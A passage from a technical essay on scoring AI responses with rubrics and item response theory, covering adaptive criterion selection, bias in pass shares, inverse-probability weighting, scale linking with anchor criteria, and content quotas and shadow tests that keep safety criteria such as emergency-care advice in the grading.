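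Jewsbury and colleagues call this external selection, since it uses information from outside the test, whereas internal selection uses earlier answers. Their simulation shows how calibration should account for each. For external selection, they assigned easy, medium or hard questions to three groups whose average abilities were −1, 0 and 1. Treating everyone as a single group in the calibration underestimated the questions' discrimination by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, while modelling the three groups left a bias of at most 0.03.

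The opposite advice applies to internal selection, where earlier answers determine which questions an examinee gets. With simulated examinees, ignoring the route left a bias of at most 0.02. Treating the routes as separate groups overestimated discrimination by 0.67 to 0.81, because it used the routing answers twice, once as answers and once to define the groups. A developer who calibrates criteria on adaptively collected verdicts should therefore not control for the path each response took.

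The selection of criteria based on earlier verdicts can be ignored when estimating a score only if the calculation includes every verdict that influenced the selection. Suppose a cheap model judges a reply on criterion B, then a better judge grades it on C if it passed or A if it failed, and the estimate uses only the better judge's verdict. A reply that passes B and fails C gets an estimate of −0.22, while one that fails B and passes A gets 0.20. Including the verdicts on B changes these estimates to 0.26 and −0.30, so leaving them out reverses the order of the two replies.

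Rubric Response Theory passes this test even though the criteria chosen for one response depend on the verdicts on seven others. All those verdicts are recorded, and given them, the choice of the next criterion does not depend on any response's θ. The likelihood for the group is the product of eight likelihoods, one for each response.

The argument fails if the judge reads the response before choosing criteria. Suppose a chest-pain reply satisfies A and B and fails C, D and E. With all five verdicts, the estimate of θ is −0.15. If the judge notices that the reply never mentions emergency care and drops D as impossible to assess, the estimate becomes 0.30. Knowing D's difficulty doesn't correct the estimate, because the calculation contains no verdict on D. If the judge drops D exactly when a reply would fail it, the correct likelihood includes the term 1 − P for D, just as it would if the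 judge had recorded a failure.

Some preference judges make this kind of choice without recording it. Roy and colleagues gave a judge two responses and a list of criteria, told it that not all the criteria apply to every comparison, and asked only which response was better. The choice can't be modeled because there is no record of which criteria the judge set aside. Their separate applicability check is safer because it doesn't show the response. It tests whether a judge could meaningfully score a response to the prompt on a criterion.

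Selecting the criteria on which two responses differ also violates the condition, since the choice depends on verdicts the system hasn't yet collected. This selection can exaggerate the gap between their scores. If one response satisfies seven of ten criteria and the other six, and they differ on three, judging only those three increases the gap from 0.10 to 0.33.

### When examinees choose their own questions

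Tests for people have long involved selection that depends on the answers. Some exams let candidates pick three essay questions out of five, for example, and candidates choose the ones they expect to answer well. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, asked history students which of two topics they preferred and then had them write on both. Scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic. Depending on the topic, 61% to 92% of students did better on the one they had preferred.

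Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, found that examinees' choice of questions can also reveal their proficiency, perhaps as reliably as grading their answers. In the notation above, the selection terms can contain nearly as much information about θ as the verdict terms, so dropping them can discard much of the likelihood.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out what a standard analysis requires in these exams. Except in extraordinary circumstances, once we know the observed answers, the choice must be unrelated both to the answers the examinee would have given to the omitted questions and to the examinee's ability. They also simulated choices between pairs of questions. Random choices caused almost no bias. When able examinees nearly always took the easier question and weak ones the harder, the easy questions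 came out too easy, the hard ones came out too hard, and the ability estimates were biased as well. (Real weak candidates probably don't seek out hard questions so reliably, so the size of the bias may not carry over.)

Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, called choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless the characteristics that determine the choice are irrelevant to what the test measures. Similarly, a rubric rule that skips a spelling criterion because the judge can't read the reply's language may do no harm if language is unrelated to the quality being scored. But skipping a criterion because the reply doesn't cover its subject could bias the score, since the omission may itself be a fault.

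Adjusting scores statistically for differences in difficulty requires evidence that exams rarely produce when they let people choose questions. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, point out that the adjustment depends on how examinees would have done on the questions they didn't choose. Wainer and Thissen's solution is to collect answers from an unselected sample of motivated examinees, which takes a lot of extra work.

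Rubric grading has an advantage here because skipped criteria can still be judged later. A developer could judge the full rubric on a random sample of responses and see whether the skipped criteria fail more often than the response curves predict. If they do, the selection isn't ignorable. Checking a few hundred responses would take far less judging than running the full rubric on every response, and I see no good reason for a system that selects criteria using the response text to omit this check.

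### How the pass share can reverse an order

Ignorable selection protects estimates of θ but not the pass share, which still favours replies that face easy criteria. The table compares a strong reply (θ = 1.5) with a weak one (θ = −1) when the judge checks each on only two of the chest-pain criteria. The estimates of θ use the known parameters and the usual standard normal prior, and both columns are averages over the possible verdicts.

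| Reply | Criteria judged | Average pass share | Average estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | C and E (hard) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Strong | A and D (easy) | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Weak | C and E (hard) | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Weak | A and D (easy) | 0.72 | −0.22 |

An adaptive rule would tend to give the strong reply the hard criteria and the weak reply the easy ones. The weak reply then passes 72% of its criteria on average, and the strong reply passes 48%. In a single comparison, the weak reply has the higher pass share 50% of the time, the strong reply has it 13% of the time, and they tie 37% of the time. Ranking the replies by estimated θ, using the same verdicts, puts the strong reply first 88% of the time.

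A longer adaptive test still has this problem. In the ideal design that Chang and Ying analyse, each new item's difficulty equals the current ability estimate. As the estimate improves, every examinee's chance of passing the next item approaches one half, so with enough items everyone's pass share ends up near 0.5. If a system selected criteria adaptively and reported the pass share, the differences it was meant to measure would gradually disappear from its scores.

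### Valid likelihoods and biased estimates

Removing the reversal can still leave the estimate biased. A likelihood is valid if it correctly describes how well each value of θ accounts for the verdicts, but an estimator based on a valid likelihood is unbiased only if its average over repeated gradings also equals the true value.

A stopping rule can be ignorable and still bias the estimated pass probability. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of satisfying each of ten equally hard criteria, and the judge stops at the first failure. The rule is ignorable because the decision to stop depends only on recorded verdicts. If the failure comes at criterion n, the likelihood of the pass probability P is Pⁿ⁻¹(1 − P), just as it would be if the developer had fixed n in advance. The most likely value of P is (n − 1)/n, which is also the pass share. But averaged over all the places where judging could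 stop, this estimate is 0.61, well below the true 0.80.

Maximum likelihood estimates of θ are biased in small samples even when the rubric is fixed, and they usually make a response seem more extreme than it is. With 20 criteria like B, a response whose true quality is 1 gets an average estimate of 1.06. That average excludes the 2% of cases in which the response passes all 20 criteria and has no finite estimate. With only five such criteria, the response passes all of them in 37% of cases.

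A prior solves that problem but pulls estimates towards the average, most strongly when the verdicts carry little information. In the table, the strong reply's true quality is 1.5, but its average estimate is 0.60 on the hard criteria and only 0.17 on the easy ones, even though the selection is ignorable in both cases. If the prior correctly describes the responses being graded, the posterior mean is still right on average among responses with the same verdicts on the same criteria. But it is too low on average for this reply, so a developer comparing replies with different amounts of information should look at the uncertainty as well as the estimate.

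More verdicts reduce both kinds of bias. In Chang and Ying's ideal design, with every discrimination equal to 1, the estimate's error becomes approximately normal around zero, with a standard error of 2/√n after n verdicts, or 0.4 after 25 and 0.2 after 100. Their result for the two-parameter model requires discriminations to stay between fixed positive limits. The lower limit matters because if successive criteria had discriminations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total information could never exceed 0.41, and the estimate would never settle on the true value, however many criteria the judge checked.

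### Random selection with known probabilities

Survey statisticians can estimate a full score without any model of how quality affects verdicts. They select at random, record each item's probability of selection, and weight each selected item by one over that probability. For a rubric of K criteria with equal points, the estimate is

estimated full score = (1/K) × Σ x/π

where the sum covers the judged criteria, x is the verdict and π is the probability that the judge would check that criterion. A satisfied criterion adds 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1, as it would with full judging. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) calls the method inverse probability weighting and notes that survey samplers know it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It also gives the inclusion probability for repeated draws with replacement.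 If D has a 10% chance on each of three draws, π is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27.

Suppose a chest-pain reply satisfies criteria A, B and D but not C or E, so its full score is 0.60. The system decides independently whether to judge each criterion, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.2 for D and 0.4 for E. If it judges only B and D, the estimate is (1/0.8 + 1/0.2)/5 = 1.25, although a pass share cannot exceed 1. The average estimate over all possible selections is exactly 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.46. D causes about three-quarters of the variance because its pass is given a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 whenever it is judged. Giving every criterion a probability of 0.5 would use the same number of verdicts on average and reduce the standard deviation to 0.35. Probabilities that favour informative criteria suit estimating θ but can be a poor choice for estimating the full score.

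Dividing the weighted number of passes by the total weight of the judged criteria keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but introduces a small bias when there are few verdicts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind. A machine-learning score influences which content a language model labels, and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. If the score becomes outdated, it can widen the confidence intervals rather than bias the estimate. A rubric system that used predicted difficulties only to set the selection probabilities would be protected against bad predictions in the same way.

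Response curves can also fill in missing verdicts. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates θ from the judged questions and replaces each missing verdict with the predicted chance of a pass. It then blends the result with a weighted average of the observed verdicts, relying more on that average when past predictions have been poor relative to the sampling error. For the draw of B and D, the predictions alone would give a full score of 0.66. This estimate is much more stable than 1.25, but it inherits any bias in the curves.

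Another option uses the predictions but stays unbiased even if they are wrong. It starts with a predicted chance of passing each of the five criteria, fixed before the draw, and applies inverse-probability weights only to the differences between verdicts and predictions. With the predictions for an average reply, drawing B and D gives a score of 0.67, and the standard deviation over all draws falls from 0.46 to 0.08. D now adds little variance because nearly every reply passes it and the prediction already accounts for that. The variance would be large again for a reply that failed D.

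Unbiasedness matters most for averages over many responses. With 1,000 replies like this one, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.015 even without predictions, but any bias would remain. In a test of AI evaluation methods, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) sampled responses that participants had rejected at about twice the rate of others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A judge that was twice as likely to check a criterion the response fails would cause the same problem. A response that satisfies 80% of a long rubric would score about 0.67, and judging more responses would make the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it.

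Random selection can still adapt to the verdicts. The system draws one criterion at a time and sets the probabilities for each draw from the verdicts so far. After each draw, it divides the new verdict by the probability of drawing that criterion, then adds the number of passes already found to estimate the total number of passes. Each estimate is unbiased, and so is their average over a fixed number of draws. Suppose the system draws B first with probability 0.4 and then A with probability 0.25, and the reply satisfies both. The two estimates of the total are 2.5 and 5, their average is 3.75, and the estimated score is 0.75.

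All of these methods require every criterion to have some chance of selection. If the system never judges D, two replies that differ only on D produce the same verdicts with the same probabilities, so any estimate has the same average for both. Their full scores differ by 0.2, so no estimate can be unbiased for both. The standard adaptive loop has this problem because it chooses criteria deterministically. A minimum exposure rate for every criterion would make an unbiased estimate possible again, but a very low rate means very large weights.

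## Comparing scores that rest on different criteria

Two scores may not be comparable even when each is unbiased. Suppose one response satisfies 80% of the criteria for a question about chest pain, and another satisfies 80% of a different set for a question about sunburn. If the chest-pain criteria all have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, a response needs a latent quality of 1.89 to pass 80% of them on average. If the sunburn criteria have a difficulty of −1.5 on the same scale, a quality of −0.11 is enough. The two responses pass the same share of their criteria but differ in quality by two standard deviations.

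Adjusting for a rubric's length or points doesn't solve this problem. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, normalises scores to account for the lowest possible score on each prompt's rubric. This makes rubrics with many penalties more comparable to rubrics with few, but two rubrics with identical points can still differ in difficulty.

### A scale without a zero or a unit

Latent quality accounts for difficulty only if all the difficulties are on one scale. The chance of a pass depends on a(θ − b), which stays the same if we add a constant to every θ and b, or if we double every θ and b and halve every a. Verdicts therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit. By convention, developers set both from the calibration group, so a score of 0 means average for that group and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above it.

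Suppose a developer calibrates criterion B (names plausible causes) on ordinary chest-pain replies and gets a = 1.5 and b = 0. A second developer calibrates it on replies from a stronger model, whose quality averages 1 on the first developer's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second calibration gives a = 0.75 and b = −2, although the criterion and the judge are the same.

### Shared criteria and shared systems

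Linking means finding the two numbers, k and c, that convert one scale into another:

θ₁ = kθ₂ + c

Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by k.

One classic design includes a shared set of items in both calibrations, which for rubrics are anchor criteria. For example, the first developer might estimate the difficulties of anchors A, B and C as −1.2, 0 and 1.0, while the second estimates them as −4.4, −2.0 and 0. The mean-sigma method chooses k to match the spread of the anchors and c to match their average. The second set is twice as spread out, so k is 0.5, and matching the averages gives c = 1. A reply that scores 0 on the second scale therefore scores 1 on the first. Real estimates contain errors, so the anchors never match this exactly, but using more anchors makes k and c more precise. Developers can also fit both sets of verdicts at once, keeping each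 anchor's parameters the same across the two sets.

The other classic design has the same examinees answer both sets of questions. Li and colleagues needed it for ATLAS because fitting a whole benchmark at once was too slow. They split each benchmark into 6 to 50 subsets, calibrated each one separately, and aligned the results using the thousands of models that had answered every question, which human examinees can rarely do when the pool is large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses existing results to put whole benchmarks on one scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

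For rubrics, the systems that write the responses can serve as the shared examinees, but individual responses can't, because each one answers a single prompt. In *CalibratedRubric*, every prompt has its own criteria, but the same systems answer all the prompts, and the statistical model estimates one ability for each system.

The two designs can give different answers. Suppose ten systems satisfy 40% of the criteria on one prompt and 80% on another. If the shared systems link the two prompts, the model assigns higher difficulty to the first prompt's criteria, because the same systems answered both. But the systems may have written worse replies to the first prompt. Anchor criteria could reveal this, because the systems would also fail the anchors more often on that prompt. Shared systems are therefore suitable for comparing systems, while anchor criteria are better for deciding whether a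 particular response is good enough.

Anchor criteria have to make sense for every prompt, so they are usually general. General criteria often fail to separate good responses from bad ones, as Dhole found on HealthBench. A router that chooses criteria by prompt must always include the anchors, and an adaptive loop must apply them even when another criterion would be more informative.

### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

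*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses anchor criteria to evaluate rerankers, the models that order search results by relevance. The search query serves as the prompt, and each retrieved document serves as a response. A language model judges how relevant the documents are.

The judge first runs a tournament within each query, reading ten documents at a time and giving each a score from −5 to 5. The method keeps only the differences between these scores, converts them into probabilities that one document is better than another, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to those probabilities. In this model, a document with tournament score t₁ beats one with tournament score t₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(t₁ − t₂))). Because this probability depends only on the difference, each query's scale has its own zero. Each scale can also have its own unit, because the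 judge may be more decisive on some queries than on others.

The judge then checks every document against five yes-or-no criteria, which are the same for all queries. The parameters below are for NanoBEIR, a collection of 13 search datasets.

| Criterion | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the topic clearly matches the query | 1.17 | −2.57 |
| C2: contains specific, useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 |
| C3: names and discusses the particular entity or detail | 0.94 | −0.25 |
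| C4: directly answers the main question | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| C5: treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 |

An item response model combines the tournament with the criteria. The probability that a document with tournament score t satisfies a criterion is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(kt + c − b)))

Each query has its own k and c, while a and b are the same for all queries. As in the linking formula, kt + c is the document's quality on the common scale. On NanoBEIR, k was 0.86 at the 5th percentile and 2.72 at the 95th, so the same gap in tournament scores could mean about three times as large a difference in relevance on one query as on another. Because k is always positive, calibration can't change the order of documents within a query. To get a relevance label between 0 and 1, the method averages the five pass probabilities, weighted by discrimination.

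The most direct test of the common scale compares its scores with human grades. Schmidt and colleagues had 46 paid annotators grade 2,268 documents for 292 queries. They then averaged the scores and the annotators' grades for each query. Across queries, these two averages correlated at 0.538 before calibration and at 0.795 after it. The next table shows the correlation between the scores and grades of individual documents, pooled over all the queries in each collection.

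| Score | NanoBEIR | BRIGHT | ViDoRe v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Standardised within each query | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Calibrated with the shared criteria | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

Standardising gives every query the same average and spread, which weakens the correlation because some queries really have better documents than others. The shared criteria provide the information about those differences that standardising removes.

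The human study probably favours the method, because the annotators' questions closely resemble four of the five criteria. Years before the method existed, assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, graded passages for two sets of web searches under their own guidelines. Calibration raised the pooled correlation with those grades by only 0.031 in one set, which could be due to chance, and by 0.054 in the other.

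Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance that the judge passes a document on a criterion and the actual pass rate. On NanoBEIR, it fell from 0.371 with a weak baseline that ignores each query's scale to 0.017 with the full model. A simple logistic regression on the raw tournament scores had an even lower error of 0.007, but the regression can be right on average while being too high for some queries and too low for others. When Schmidt and colleagues compared squared errors query by query, the full model did better on 97.8% of queries.

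They also used the new relevance labels to compute nDCG, a metric that is higher when a reranker places relevant documents near the top. Among 14 rerankers on NanoBEIR, the difference in nDCG was statistically significant for 34.1% of pairs with the benchmark's human labels and 63.5% with the new labels. Linking has little to do with this improvement, because nDCG divides each reranker's score by the best possible score for the same query. Using the share of criteria passed, without the tournament, gave 60.7%. Rescaling each query's tournament scores to run from 0 to 1, without using the criteria, gave 68.6%. In the human study, leaving out calibration reversed the winner in only 7 of 289 comparisons between two rerankers.

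The choice of rubric had little effect on these rankings. On the NIST searches, Schmidt and colleagues combined 16 rubrics with 5 tournament prompts. The variants included paraphrased criteria, near-duplicates, and rubrics with one, three or seven criteria. The original combination separated 76 pairs of rerankers, and none of these pairs changed order under any rubric that still measured relevance with criteria of varied difficulty. All the other combinations together produced 20 reversals in 6,004 comparisons, 17 from a rubric with only easy criteria, 2 from one with only hard criteria, and 1 from a rubric that ignored the query. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable, but weaker evidence that the common scale is stable, because the tournament determines the order within each query.

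The method also collects far more verdicts than most rubric systems could. On NanoBEIR, the judge gives about 5,000 verdicts on the five criteria for each query. A training group of eight responses with three anchor criteria would have only 24. Even if the differences in quality between the eight responses were known exactly, and every anchor had a discrimination of 1 and the ideal difficulty, the standard error of c would be 1/√(24 × 0.25), or 0.41. With a single response, it would be 1.15. Three anchors are therefore too few to place one response accurately on a common scale.

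### When an anchor is harder on some prompts

Anchors work only if their difficulty stays the same from one kind of prompt to another. A criterion has differential item functioning if responses of equal quality to different kinds of prompts have different chances of satisfying it. A lower pass rate on one kind of prompt doesn't show this, because the responses to those prompts may be worse.

Rubric-Calibrated Preferences includes two criteria whose order of difficulty differed between collections. Criterion C3, about the particular entity or detail, was harder than C2 on NanoBEIR (−0.25 against −1.46) but easier than C2 on the NIST searches, with the same wording and judge (GPT-OSS-120B). The two collections had separate scales, so the difficulties themselves can't be compared across them. But changing a scale's zero or unit can't reverse the order of two difficulties, so at least one of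 the criteria must work differently in the two collections.

Such shifts are common in translated benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) studied about 100 language models on MGSM, a set of maths problems in 11 languages, and on a version of MMLU in 7 languages. The same models answered every version, but they couldn't serve as shared examinees because a model may be worse at maths in Swahili than in English. Dhar and colleagues therefore used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages as anchors. Among the remaining questions, 48.3% in MGSM and 31.8% in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

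An anchor whose difficulty shifts between groups of prompts distorts the score of every response linked through it. Suppose a developer links prompts about medication to other prompts by the average difficulty of three equally sharp anchors, and one anchor is 1.2 units harder on medication prompts. The average rises by 0.4, so every reply about medication scores 0.4 too low. With twelve anchors, the same shift would lower scores by only 0.1.

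Developers can catch a single faulty anchor by comparing the anchors' relative difficulties on each kind of prompt. They can then drop it or estimate its difficulty separately for each kind. This comparison can't detect a shift that affects all the anchors equally, because the verdicts would be the same if the responses were worse. Having people grade some responses to each kind of prompt could distinguish the two explanations.

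The judge can also be the cause. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term to the item response model for how much stricter a language model is on a particular item than its general severity would predict. It also describes differential rater functioning, a family of tests for judges that are biased towards particular conditions or subgroups. If one judge grades everything, a second judge, preferably human, is needed to tell whether the first is stricter about medication or the criterion is harder to meet there.

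### Which uses need a common scale

Ranking responses to one prompt doesn't require linking if the judge applies the same criteria to all of them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives preference labels by comparing two responses' scores on a shared rubric. If an adaptive loop gives the responses different criteria, those criteria need a common scale, but only within that prompt.

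Reward training usually needs no linking either, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each prompt's group of responses. Replacing every reward r in a group with kr + c, where k is positive, therefore has no effect. The first design requirement in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) is that rewards vary within a group whenever the responses differ in quality.

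Applying one threshold across prompts requires a common scale. A developer might keep only responses that score above 0.8 as training data. If the scores aren't linked, that rule keeps mediocre responses to prompts with easy rubrics and discards good responses to prompts with hard ones. The same problem arises when someone compares a system's scores on legal and medical prompts to find its weaknesses. In the human study by Schmidt and colleagues, calibration made a single threshold more useful. The researchers paired a document that annotators had rated useful with one that annotators hadn't, often from a different query. On NanoBEIR, the raw tournament score ranked the useful document higher in 82.9% of pairs, compared with 93.9% for the calibrated score. The gains on the other two collections were 3 and 5 percentage points.

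### Averaging over many prompts

Most benchmarks average scores over many prompts without linking them, on the assumption that easy and hard rubrics will balance out. These averages can show which of two systems is better if both answer the same prompts, a judge applies the same criteria to both, and one system is at least as good as the other on every kind of prompt. A hard rubric then lowers both averages but can't reverse their order.

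If two systems are each better on different kinds of prompts, which one scores higher can depend on how difficult the rubrics are. Suppose the first system has a quality of 0.5 on legal prompts and −0.5 on medical prompts, and the second has the reverse. If the legal criteria have a difficulty of 0 and the medical ones −3, all with a discrimination of 1, the first system passes 62% of the legal criteria and 92% of the medical ones, and the second passes 38% and 97%. The first system leads by about 10 points on average, although the two are equally good overall. Easy rubrics shrink the differences between systems, so they have less influence on the average gap.

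When systems answer different prompts, their average scores are comparable only if the prompts are random samples from the same population. If differences in difficulty between prompts move the pass share by a standard deviation of 0.20, comparing two systems on 100 separate prompts each adds an error of about 0.03, which falls to about 0.01 with 1,000 prompts each. But if users take their harder questions to the stronger system, its average will be too low however many prompts it answers. Selecting criteria based on earlier verdicts can bias the pass share in a similar way, even when the systems answer the same prompts. Averaging also doesn't help when the decision concerns a single response, such as whether to include it in a training set.

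## Keeping every quality and every serious failure in the measurement

Fisher information does not measure how much harm a failure would do. In the chest-pain rubric, the adaptive loop never selects criterion D (says when to seek emergency care) among its first three, whatever the verdicts on the other criteria. If grading stops after three verdicts, it therefore cannot identify which replies leave out the emergency advice.

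### What it costs to skip a criterion

The expected loss from skipping a criterion is the chance that the response fails it, multiplied by the loss from missing that failure. The table measures losses in verdicts, so a loss of 20 means that missing the failure is as bad as having to obtain 20 verdicts. The losses from missed failures are made up, and the other figures are for an average response.

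| Criterion | Information | Chance of failure | Cost of a missed failure | Expected loss if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses plain language | 0.18 | 0.23 | 5 | 1.2 |
| B: names plausible causes | 0.56 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| C: asks about other symptoms | 0.26 | 0.77 | 10 | 7.7 |
| D: says when to seek emergency care | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 47 |
| E: handles current medication correctly | 0.10 | 0.96 | 20 | 19 |

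Ranking the criteria by expected loss nearly reverses their ranking by information. Skipping D saves one verdict per reply but adds an average loss equivalent to 47 verdicts. D would be worth judging even if a missed failure were only as bad as 22 extra verdicts, or 24 if the judge wrongly passes 10% of failures.

Judging D isn't enough, though, because the score barely reflects how serious the failure is. D has the same discrimination as A, so under the logistic model a reply that fails only D gets the same estimated quality as one that fails only A, 1.15. That is more than one standard deviation above average, even though the reply never tells someone with chest pain when to get help. More accurate parameters wouldn't fix this, because θ isn't meant to measure harm.

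Other statistical filters have the same problem. In one block of data in *CalibratedRubric*, a filter that favoured criteria with varied verdicts kept none of the high-risk ones.

### When a rubric covers two qualities

Selection by information can also drop a whole quality. Suppose a rubric is meant to measure usefulness and safety equally. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two qualities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The construct is their average, (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. Its variance is (1 + ρ)/2, and so is its covariance with θ₁. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

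correlation between θ₁ and the construct = √((1 + ρ)/2)

If ρ is 0.3, the correlation is 0.81. A system that measured usefulness perfectly and ignored safety would leave 35% of the variance in the construct unexplained, and adding usefulness criteria could not reduce that. If every criterion had a discrimination of 1 and the ideal difficulty, six criteria on each quality would do as well as the perfect measure of usefulness. With 20 such criteria, the correlation would be 0.87 if they were split equally and 0.74 if they were all about usefulness.

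An adaptive rule that assumes a single quality, as Rubric Response Theory does, may choose the worse of these two designs. If most of the pool is about usefulness, the fitted scale will mostly reflect usefulness. A safety criterion with a discrimination of 1.5 on its own quality would appear to have a discrimination of about 0.34 and about one-nineteenth of its true peak information. The rule would pass over it as vague, although it measures safety sharply.

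### Content quotas

Designers of licensing exams know this problem well. *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (2025) points out that maximising information at each step can't guarantee that the chosen questions follow an exam's content plan. The simplest remedy is a quota for each content area. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, describes the widely used method of Kingsbury and Zara:

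1. Set a target share of the test for each content area.
2. Before each question, calculate the share that each area has had so far.
3. Find the area that is furthest below its target.
4. Ask the most informative unused question from that area, update the ability estimate, and return to step 2.

The method uses shares instead of counts, so it suits tests of any length. Its weakness, according to Han, is that every examinee gets the content areas in the same order. A modified version can choose from any area that hasn't reached its maximum, which makes the order less predictable and leaves more questions to choose from. Predictability doesn't matter in rubric grading because the response is already finished. The original method is safer for a system that may stop early, because the modified one can leave an area until last. The choice has little effect on precision. *A comparison of three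 content balancing methods* found no systematic difference in efficiency between these two methods and a third.

An adaptive test without quotas can keep selecting the same few questions. In *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Hull and colleagues (2024) calibrated a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics on the answers of 2,712 Japanese university students. They then simulated a course in which students take nine short adaptive tests, each starting from the previous estimate of their ability. Without constraints, a five-question test almost always included the same four questions, all with high discrimination. The fifth was usually one of two others, and the remaining 24 questions hardly ever appeared.

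Yasuda and colleagues then set quotas for the test's five topics, such as kinematics and Newton's third law, in proportion to the number of questions on each in the full test. If the first question was about kinds of forces, the next four came from the other four topics in random order. The sixth was about kinds of forces, because that topic made up 20% of the questions so far and its target was 33%. A student could also see the same question in only a limited number of the nine tests. The table gives the average error in estimated ability, in standard deviations.

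| Questions per test | No constraints | Quotas and limits on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| 15 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The constraints raised the error by 14% with five questions and by 8% with ten. By interpolation, the constrained test would need about nine questions to be as precise as the unconstrained test with five. Some of the added error comes from the limits on repetition. With 15 questions, the limits never applied, and the quotas alone didn't raise the error.

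The simulation can only measure the accuracy lost to quotas, because it generated every answer from a single ability. If some students understood the third law much better than kinematics, the four favourite questions could give a precise estimate of the wrong ability, and these errors wouldn't reflect that. Bartroff and colleagues also measured only the loss of accuracy, in simulated pass/fail tests. With 50 questions and no constraints, the test correctly failed 95% of examinees with an ability of −1.95. With quotas and exposure limits, it reached that rate only for examinees with an ability of −2.11 or lower.

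A quota guarantees that a test covers a topic, but the test may still omit the most important question on that topic. Two questions on the Force Concept Inventory had fairly high discrimination but almost never appeared, even with quotas, because they were too easy. The chest-pain rubric has the same problem. Suppose the judge must check one criterion on communication (A), one on medical content (B or C) and one on safety (D or E), and always takes the most informative criterion from the groups it hasn't covered. It starts with B. It checks D only if the reply fails both B and A, and otherwise checks E. Only 12% of average replies fail both, so a criterion like D needs its own rule.

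### Shadow tests

Quotas become harder to satisfy when they overlap. Suppose the judge can check only three criteria. They must include one on communication (A), one on safety (D or E) and two about the user's own situation (C and E). Only the set A, C, E satisfies all three rules. If the loop starts with B, the most informative criterion, it can't satisfy them with the two checks it has left.

Van der Linden and Reese (1998), in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, avoid this by planning a complete test before every choice. The method is called a shadow test because the examinee never sees most of the planned questions. Fink, König and Frey (2024), in *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, set out the steps for PISA, the international survey of school students:

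1. Start with a provisional estimate of ability.
2. Build a full-length test that meets every constraint, includes all the questions already asked, and has the most information at the current estimate.
3. Ask the most informative unused question in that test, and return the rest to the pool.
4. Update the estimate and go back to step 2, until the test is over.

Step 2 is an integer programming problem. Each question i gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the test includes the question and 0 if it doesn't. The program then has to

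maximise Σ Iᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = n

where Iᵢ is the question's information and n is the length of the test. Every other constraint is also a sum of these variables. PISA's reading test has 36 questions, and between 4 and 6 of them must test the skill it calls "represent", so the x values of those questions must add up to at least 4 and at most 6. To make sure that the judge always checks D, a rubric developer only has to add the constraint x_D = 1.

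In the example with overlapping rules, the shadow test would consist of A, C and E, and judging would start with C. These three criteria have only about half the total information of A, B and C, so strict rules sacrifice a lot of information in such a small pool. When the rules conflict with the budget, rubric developers can add one more verdict, an option that testing agencies often lack.

### Estimating several qualities at once

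Multidimensional selection gives each response a separate estimate for every quality, so that a precise estimate of usefulness can't hide a poor estimate of safety. With θ now standing for a list of qualities, the chance of satisfying a criterion is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(α·θ − b)))

where α lists the criterion's discrimination on each quality, and α·θ multiplies each quality by its discrimination and adds the results. (Here b is an intercept, so it isn't on the same scale as θ.) The information from a verdict is a matrix, P(1 − P)ααᵀ, and the matrices for separate verdicts add up. Inverting the total gives the approximate variance of each estimate and the covariances between them.

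The selection rule must reduce that matrix to a single number. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe one rule that minimises the sum of the variances and another that minimises the determinant, which measures the volume of uncertainty. Segall's 1996 version uses the determinant and includes a prior, which matters for short rubrics.

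Suppose usefulness and safety again correlate at 0.3, and the sum of their variances starts at 2. Each usefulness criterion in the pool has an information of 0.56, and each safety criterion has 0.25. A usefulness verdict would reduce the sum to 1.61 and a safety verdict would reduce it to 1.78, so the judge starts with usefulness. A second usefulness verdict would then reduce the sum to 1.42 and a safety verdict would reduce it to 1.41, so the rule switches to safety. A one-dimensional rule would have continued with the more informative usefulness criteria.

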